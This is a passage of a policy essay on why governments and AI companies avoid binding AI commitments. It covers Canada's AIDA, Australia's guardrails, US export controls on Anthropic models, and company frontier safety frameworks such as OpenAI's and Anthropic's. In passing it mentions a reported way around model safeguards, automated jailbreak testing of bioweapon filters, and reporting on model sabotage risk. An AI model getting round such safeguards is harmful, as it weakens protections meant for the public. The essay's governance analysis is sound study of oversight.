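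A similar dispute could arise over hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That is plausible for a tool that only checks whether an application is complete, but much less so for one whose rankings determine which applicants a manager considers. Under OMB's rules, human oversight does not by itself make a system low-impact.

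## Why political leaders and companies settle for strategies without obligations

Agencies that avoid promises for fear of blame still answer to political leaders, who could demand dates and budgets or put obligations into law. Between 2022 and 2026, leaders in Canada, Australia and the United States all considered binding rules for AI and then chose less strict measures. The reasons for that choice may not explain why AI strategies lack commitments, because the rules would mainly have bound companies, while a strategy mainly concerns what the government itself will do.

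### Three retreats from binding rules

In June 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have imposed duties on companies that make or run "high-impact" AI systems, with criminal penalties for some breaches. The bill died on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* recounts. The Liberals won the next election under Mark Carney and could have brought AIDA back. Instead, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", as the radio station CKOM reported. The law firm DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) found no sign in the 2026 strategy that the government intends to revive a general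 AI law.

Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, on matters such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Labor won re-election in May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced him. The government released its National AI Plan that December without the guardrails. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that small changes can deal with particular harms. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) described the work as paused, but *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called the decision a "major reversal". Experts criticised the plan's lack of measurable targets, according to Startup Daily's *How Australia's National AI Plan squibbed it on regulation* (2025).

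President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21, 2026, but called off the signing, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of the United States' lead in AI (quoted in the newsletter Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing for new models. In the order he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The signed order otherwise kept many features of the draft, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

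### Credit at the launch, costs after the election

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that legislators who want to be re-elected put much of their effort into claiming credit for benefits and taking popular positions. A politician can take a position just by stating it, and voters may reward the statement whether or not anything follows. Launching an AI strategy lets a leader claim credit and take a position right away. A firm promise creates difficulties later, such as higher spending or a fight with an industry.

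Voters will not see the main results of recent strategies before they next vote. Canada's next election is due by October 2029, but its targets for jobs, the public supercomputer and business adoption are for 2031 or later. Cyprus elects a president in 2028, but its targets are for 2032. A large computer takes years to build, so a distant date alone does not suggest that a government is avoiding accountability. But a government that wanted voters to hold it to account could also have published an early milestone, such as a signed construction contract by 2028. Canada's key actions include no such milestone for the supercomputer.

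The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described another problem of timing, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government's best plan today can stop being its best choice later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it plans not to build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the better choice. People who foresee this will build unless a law forbids it.

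A minister may announce strict AI rules for a future date so that companies prepare for them. If companies instead hire staff and sign up customers without preparing, enforcing the rules would do visible damage, which gives the minister a reason to back down. Companies that expect this have little reason to prepare, so the rules can fail.

Time inconsistency is an argument for binding promises, so it cannot by itself explain why leaders avoid them. Mayhew's account completes the explanation, because a leader who has already received credit at the launch loses little when companies later stop believing the promise.

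Time inconsistency partly explains the Canadian and Australian cases. Both governments proposed binding rules before an election, and the same party dropped them after winning it, so a change of governing party does not explain the reversal. But by then Trump had returned to office and was putting pressure on other countries over their technology policies. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (Black, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States challenged Canada's tax on digital services, which Carney then withdrew. If ministers dropped the binding rules in response to this new pressure, that was not time inconsistency, which would have led them to back down even without it.

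Short time horizons make binding promises less attractive to leaders, but leaders who expect to lose office also have good reason to bind their successors. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups in power write detailed legal requirements partly because their opponents will one day run the agencies. Leaders who want binding rules may still lack the votes to pass them. Trudeau's Liberals were far behind in the polls in 2024, so by Moe's logic they should have hurried to pass AIDA, but they lacked a majority and could not pass it alone.

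### Organised companies and a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 40 million people $20 each. The public would gain $800 million and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Each company would have reason to spend millions to stop it, but hardly anyone would give up a day's work to support it when they would save only $20.

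Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) held no public consultation before it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. According to Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, it then held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill, only nine of them with civil society groups. Brandusescu and Sieber also object that ISED is responsible for both promoting and regulating the AI industry. AIDA would have created a commissioner to enforce the law, but ISED's minister would have decided how much power the commissioner had.

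Companies do not seem to have shaped the first draft, though. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that the government had not significantly consulted industry either. Any influence companies had came later. Four of the largest testified to a parliamentary committee in early 2024, and openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology* records what they wanted.

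| Company | Main objections to AIDA | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | "High impact" was too vague and might cover autocorrect on a traffic ticket; criminal penalties would discourage innovation | Rules for specific high-risk uses, and more time |
| Google | One set of rules cannot suit every use of AI | Duties in proportion to the risk of each use, based on international standards |
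| Meta | The bill treated content moderation as high-impact and gave officials wide powers to audit companies | Duties for general-purpose AI in line with international frameworks |
| Microsoft | AI that plans delivery routes would face the same duties as AI that decides on mortgages; criminal penalties | Duties graded by risk, and a different approach to enforcement |

All four companies said they supported regulation, and none asked the committee in its opening statement to abandon the bill. Some of their objections were reasonable. A legislator could agree with Microsoft about delivery routes and still want strict duties for mortgage decisions. But several of the requests would have weakened AIDA as well as narrowed its scope. Meta offered as models a G7 process, work by the OECD and a set of White House commitments, none of which legally bound companies. If Canada had matched its duties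 to these, they would have been close to voluntary.

Lobbying records show much less than the testimony does. In 2024 Amazon and Google lobbied the federal government more than five other large technology and media companies did, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2024 Tech Lobby Annual Report*. But Black and colleagues found that many entries in the official registry give only basic facts, such as the company and the department it lobbied. LinkedIn's entry on an online harms bill gave the subject as "online harms, protection of minors and their data online", but not what LinkedIn wanted. Outsiders can therefore count meetings but usually cannot link them to changes in a bill. Companies also do not have to disclose what they spend on lobbying.

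Technology companies' influence has limits, even in the cases described by Black and colleagues, who think the companies have too much of it. Canada passed the Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay for news, despite opposition from Google and Meta. Google reduced its costs under the law by negotiating a cap of $100 million a year on its payments, and Meta did so by blocking news on its platforms in Canada. In the United States, AI companies spent $150 million in 2025 lobbying for a ban on state AI laws. The proposal failed twice in Congress before Trump took up the idea in an executive order.

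Companies were not AIDA's only opponents, so the government could not have saved the bill simply by standing up to industry. Attard-Frost (2025) describes critics who opposed it because of its closed consultation, vague requirements and lack of independent oversight. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that such faults delayed the bill until it died. A stronger bill might have won over these critics and passed sooner, though it would probably have met more resistance from companies.

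Groups that speak for the public can sometimes overcome Olson's problem if they already have members and staff. Penrose (2026) reported in *Lobbying heats up in anticipation of Internet safety bill* that child protection agencies lobbied alongside Google and TikTok on Canada's new online safety bill in 2026. Johnson wrote that Australian business got what it wanted on the guardrails, but that the government also seemed to meet some of the unions' demands about workers.

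Not all companies prefer voluntary rules. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a clear and transparent law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had a strong reason to say this, because the government had just restricted two of its models without such a process. A careful company can also gain from binding rules, since its rivals then have to pay for the same precautions. Large companies may welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, so a company that asks for regulation may be acting in its own interest.

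### Copying other governments

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal policies partly because outsiders expect them to. Organisations often keep these policies separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. Schools, for example, carefully check teachers' qualifications but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations alike. Organisations may yield to a body they depend on, copy successful peers when they are unsure what to do, or hire professionals who all had the same training.

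Three pressures could affect a ministry that is writing an AI strategy. The European Commission urged EU member states to produce one, governments with few AI specialists can borrow from earlier strategies, and the same international organisations advise many countries. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that support for research and for ethical AI has become a "baseline" for any credible strategy. A ministry can copy another country's ethical principles without having that country's budget, so imitation tends to spread the parts of a strategy that cost least.

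Similar strategies are weak evidence of imitation, however, because governments facing the same technology may independently reach the same conclusions. Faveri and Bhasin warn against inferring influence from similarity without studying how policies developed over time. Showing decoupling requires comparing a policy with practice, and practice can be stricter than the policy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that after AIDA failed to pass, Treasury Board rules still governed how Canada's federal departments used AI, and Ontario was advancing its own legislation.

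Governments can also copy binding rules. Carney's government revived the privacy law from Bill C-27 as Bill C-36, but did not revive C-27's AI law, AIDA. According to Brandusescu and Sieber, ISED had long treated the EU's data protection law as the standard to match. Canada already had a privacy commissioner, who on the day the AI strategy came out reported a 109% rise in complaints. Nearly 700 data breaches had affected more than 20 million Canadians, according to DLA Piper. AI regulation had no comparable established foreign model and no Canadian regulator to publish yearly evidence of harm.

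Companies choose foreign examples that suit their case. Amazon told the Canadian committee that the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia had left AI rules to existing regulators. Microsoft offered a law firm's list of 11 ways AIDA went further than the EU's AI Act. A minister who wants to keep up with other countries may therefore hear mostly about those with looser rules.

### Fear of losing investment to other countries

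A government may want AI rules but fear being the first to adopt them. If companies can move to a country without rules, the first government loses jobs and tax revenue and may not make the technology any safer. Every government could then end up with weaker rules than it would have chosen if the others had agreed to act too.

Leaders have often given this reason themselves, as Trump did when he cancelled the May signing. Canada's technology companies criticised AIDA as potentially stricter than the EU's AI Act. According to DLA Piper, people saw such strictness as untenable for a middle-sized country trying to attract AI companies. Amazon's witness began by telling Canadian legislators about plans to invest nearly $25 billion in the country by 2037, then criticised the bill. Australia's plan aims to improve the country's reputation as a place to invest in AI, according to IAPP's *Australia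 unveils AI policy roadmap*. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison thought the government had chosen light regulation to speed up investment.

The fear that companies would leave Canada may be exaggerated, and ministers may have given up rules to prevent departures that would never have happened. AIDA would have covered AI systems that companies sold in Canada, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving a laboratory to Texas. A company can still withdraw a product, as Meta did with news, and that threat is more credible in a small market than in a large one. But none of the four companies threatened in its opening statement to leave Canada.

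Fear of losing investment also explains only part of the problem. It gives governments a reason to avoid imposing new duties on companies, but investors would not leave Canada because the government set a date for its supercomputer or named an official to run a training programme. Company lobbying is similarly limited as an explanation, since AI companies generally benefit from firm public spending plans. The timing of political credit and the copying of easily produced content better explain why governments avoid promises about their own work.

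### Whether AI changes too fast for fixed promises

Officials and companies also defend loose strategies with the serious argument that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in a few years. Meta told the Canadian committee that AI was "advancing so quickly" that rules for specific technologies could soon become irrelevant.

Suppose a government is considering an AI project that costs 100. If the technology develops well, it will be worth 150, and if the technology develops badly, it will be worth 20. The two outcomes are equally likely. A government that promises now to build the project gains 50 in the good case and loses 80 in the bad one, an average loss of 15. If it promises to build only in the good case, it gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 25.

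Uncertainty therefore justifies avoiding an unconditional promise, but not a conditional one. A government could also get the average gain of 25 by promising nothing and building if the good case appeared. But the project may be worth less if other people don't prepare for it. Suppose it is worth its full 150 only if universities train staff in advance, which they will do only if they trust the government to build it, and that it is otherwise worth 110. Promising nothing then yields an average gain of only 5.

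The conditional promise works only if someone can tell which case has occurred. The next table shows what happens if officials sometimes misjudge the case and are equally likely to be wrong in either one.

| How often officials judge the case correctly | Average result of the conditional promise |
|---|---|
| 100% | Gain of 25 |
| 90% | Gain of 18.5 |
| 80% | Gain of 12 |
| 62% | About zero |
| 50% | Loss of 7.5 |

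A promise can be worthwhile even if officials make quite a few mistakes, but the government should promise nothing if they can do no better than guess.

Some conditions for action are too hard to write. In 2021 few officials could have written a useful condition about chatbots, because they did not expect hundreds of millions of people to use them within a few years. Other conditions, such as AI becoming "transformative", have no agreed measure. Sometimes only an interested party can check the condition, as when a company is the only one able to test its own model. A ministry can also control whether a condition is met. If it promises to act "when resources permit", it can avoid acting by never asking for the money. And a condition is useless if the harm arrives before anyone can see that it has been met. Companies' promises about dangerous capabilities face many of these difficulties too.

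A government that can't write a good condition can still commit to a procedure. For example, Australia's ministers could have promised to adopt the guardrails if a named reviewer found by a fixed date that existing law left a serious gap. A legislature can also let a regulator update the details of a law as the technology changes. AIDA's original text did this by leaving the criteria for "high-impact" systems to later regulations.

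That flexibility did not protect AIDA from criticism. Critics called its scope vague, and when the minister proposed a list of high-impact uses, Amazon still thought the definition too ambiguous and Meta objected to the inclusion of content moderation. Some of these complaints were about who would have to comply rather than how fast AI was changing. Meta also asked for rules based on risks and outcomes, which can still be binding, rather than opposing regulation altogether.

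Governments could fill many of the gaps in their AI strategies without predicting how AI will develop. For example, they could name the official in charge of a programme and the month of its first review.

### Binding orders behind a voluntary American policy

The United States shows that a government can keep its stated policy voluntary and still force companies to act. In the June 2 order, Trump gave officials 60 days to design a framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers who took part could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other partners. The order said these provisions could not be used to create a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that a licensing system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and Trump cited no such law.

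The order set firm deadlines for officials. For example, the treasury secretary had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies would coordinate the repair of software flaws. Trump also told the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models the framework would cover, so the public can't check whether a model meets the condition for coverage.

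Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes press reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

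Lutnick relied on export-control law, which earlier governments had not applied to AI in this way. He cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The rule is meant for particular countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreign nationals of every country. It was unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally did not, and a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic still complied immediately because of the threat of penalties, although a court might later have found the order unlawful.

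The order also skipped the interagency review that often weakens strategies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. This meant one department could immediately ban a company. But reviewers might have questioned the order's legal basis or foreseen that the models would go offline worldwide.

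On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the restrictions on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the standoff lasted 18 days. Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in July.

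*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI gave up the open launch it had planned, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Still, nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

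The officials' motive is also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that they were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for the security concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities. Either way, officials acted against one company without publishing a general rule that others could follow. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described this approach as case-by-case interventions.

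RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, the same risk Trump had cited when he cancelled the May signing. Fear of foreign competition therefore cannot fully explain this behaviour. The administration seems to have objected less to controlling AI companies than to committing itself to fixed rules. A voluntary policy let it still present itself as an opponent of regulation and decide each case as it wished.

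Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The government had agreed in September to settle a public records dispute over the framework with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. It later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies can learn from Lutnick's letters what the government once ordered, but no public rule explains what might lead to the next order.

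## Company AI safety frameworks and promises tied to future capabilities

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, in which they try to set their own rules for dangerous models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Companies don't need approval from an agency or minister to make these promises, but they compete with rivals that may have promised less.

### How an if-then commitment works

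An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition arises. In a safety framework, it has four parts. The capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with a science degree make a biological weapon. A test shows whether the model can do it. If it can, the company must have a safeguard in place, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or security that stops thieves from copying the model. If the safeguard is not ready, the company pauses development or release until it is.

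Promises tied to future capabilities were meant to bind a company despite uncertainty about how fast AI will develop, because a test result rather than a date triggers the obligation. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must act or visibly break its word. The prospect of a pause also gives staff a reason to prepare the safeguard early, since their own product will be delayed if it isn't ready.

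OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in August 2026. After testing a forthcoming model called Astra, it said it could not rule out a Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to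 exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month, with stronger safeguards.

All four parts of the commitment seem to have worked, and OpenAI acted before it had proof that the capability existed. But it decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

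OpenAI started rewriting its framework as Astra neared the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company considered the original, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

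### What twelve frameworks commit companies to do

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI. It covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks as promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published one.

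The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than firm wording such as "we will".

| Area | What it covers | Highest score | Median | Best provisions of all twelve combined |
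|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Which dangers the company looks for | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | How much risk it accepts, and its thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards, and checks that they work | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | All 65 criteria | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

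Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which compares a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. Even by that standard, a company would score 54% (last column), three times the median, just by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion.

Stelling and colleagues found loose wording in every part of the if-then promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored 10% or less on specifying how often they would test their models. Google DeepMind listed safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold, and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. xAI only described what it had already done, writing that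 it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development.

Companies can be more specific when they choose to be. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Ten of the twelve companies also scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. It is easier to describe a procedure than to name the result that would make the company stop, much as the Defense Department's drafters found it easier to write goals than budgets.

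The researchers caution that they scored texts, not conduct. A company may take precautions it does not publish, or break promises that earned it a good score. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. The study also does not measure whether a commitment is adequate. A company could earn a good score for stating a clear threshold, even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

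Other evaluators have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Google DeepMind's text relied more on discretionary phrases. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Anthropic's leading score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. In February 2026, the company removed the promise to pause. If assessed again, Anthropic would probably get less credit for its planned safeguards and more for its reporting.

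### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic originally built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In the 2025 version, Anthropic still promised publicly that it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a change log that shows how the company's promises have changed. The table lists the main changes.

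| Version | Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | Safety levels, regular tests and a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; less specific rules for tests and safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping states develop weapons |
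| 2.2 | May 2025 | Its next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing major |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; stricter future safeguards became recommendations to the industry | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews |

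Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to avoid rushed work after it missed a deadline. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and said the delay had improved the tests' quality. The lapse was minor, but Anthropic could identify it only because the promise was precise.

The promise to pause also had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund and published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

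Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, including filters, access controls and security measures, on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to report on the risk that its models could sabotage important work. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

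Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risks, in which case it must match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic considers a situation like this likely enough to prepare for, and gave that as its reason for rewriting the framework. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic can still choose to pause in other cases.

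Anthropic's new Risk Reports give outsiders more information than its old policy did. Every three to six months, the company must publish an assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only when the public report on a very capable model leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

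The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals that Anthropic explicitly does not treat as "hard commitments". Most of them nevertheless have a result and a date, which very few of the key actions in Canada's strategy do. Anthropic also publishes a log of how they turn out:

- It met a goal for testing its own defences before the January 2027 target. An automated system matched or beat the best human attempt to get past its biological weapons filters in all 24 comparisons.
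- It moved the deadline for part of an experimental security project from May 15 to September 30, 2026, because it wanted to work on other security improvements first. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the project's goals.
- It retired a goal on keeping its models in line with its published principles, after doing some of the work less extensively than it had intended.

As of October 19, Anthropic's roadmap included a policy proposal on outside evaluators, due on December 15, and a large set of security improvements, due in July 2027. Another goal, due by January 15, 2027, will be easy to meet because Anthropic can publish either a proposal on how governments could influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

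Like the Helsinki Final Act, these goals are fairly precise but not binding. Anthropic's willingness to record a retired goal makes the log more credible. But the company still chooses the goals and judges the results, and the public version leaves out some details for security reasons.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

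Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the old policy had given Anthropic bad incentives. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed safeguards it could not build soon and would have had to pause for a long time. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt great pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track.

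Anthropic's announcements show how much deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold depended on judgement. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer had that threshold.

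Karnofsky argued that a safety goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He credited the old policy with pushing many teams to work together on filters that resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). But to protect against theft by powerful states, staff could either try long shots that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

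He also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in such a "grey zone" might persuade nobody and fall behind.

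Critics objected first to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions. Anthropic could answer that the policy had always contained an exception, but Williams and Freund point out that the company had given the impression that the pause was binding and had not corrected it.

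Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Under the rewritten policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Its conduct depends on its rivals under both policies, but under the old one it would have had to justify doing less than it had promised. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's first policy will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adopting the new reports.

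They disliked the update at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports and the roadmap. Still, they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

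Karnofsky's point about incentives is persuasive, but it is as much an argument against companies testing themselves as against promising to pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and given the final judgement to an outside evaluator who would lose nothing if the model failed. An outsider might have found the evidence just as unclear, but would have been under less pressure to read it in the company's favour. Anthropic has moved only part of the way, by letting the trust request reviews and agreeing to give embedded evaluators deeper access.

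OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed even when doing so delays a product. But the delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI could build the safeguards it needed. Anthropic faced requirements that Karnofsky thought might take years to meet, and the Astra case does not show that a company would declare a threshold crossed under those conditions.

OpenAI has its own exception for competition. In 2025 it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. If several companies reserve this right, one such release could let all of them lower their standards without breaking a promise.

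### What happens when a law enforces a company's own promises

Two governments have since attached legal duties to these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. Stelling and colleagues explain that the act requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

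The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

California's SB 53 makes a company's promises more binding but lets the company decide how precise they are, which could reward vague drafting. If Anthropic again finished its tests three days late, and the deadline was in a framework that the law covered, California could call that a violation, but a company that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" could be months late without clearly breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This uncertainty gives cautious companies another reason to promise less.

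The incentive is weaker than it first appears because the fine is small. For a company that earns billions of dollars a year, $1 million matters much less than delaying a major model. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to defend its safety record in court, and those consequences probably influence drafters more than the fine does. But like the fine, they fall mainly on companies that have promised something specific.

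Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents for regulators that are separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced its own version on May 28. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and addresses legal requirements elsewhere.

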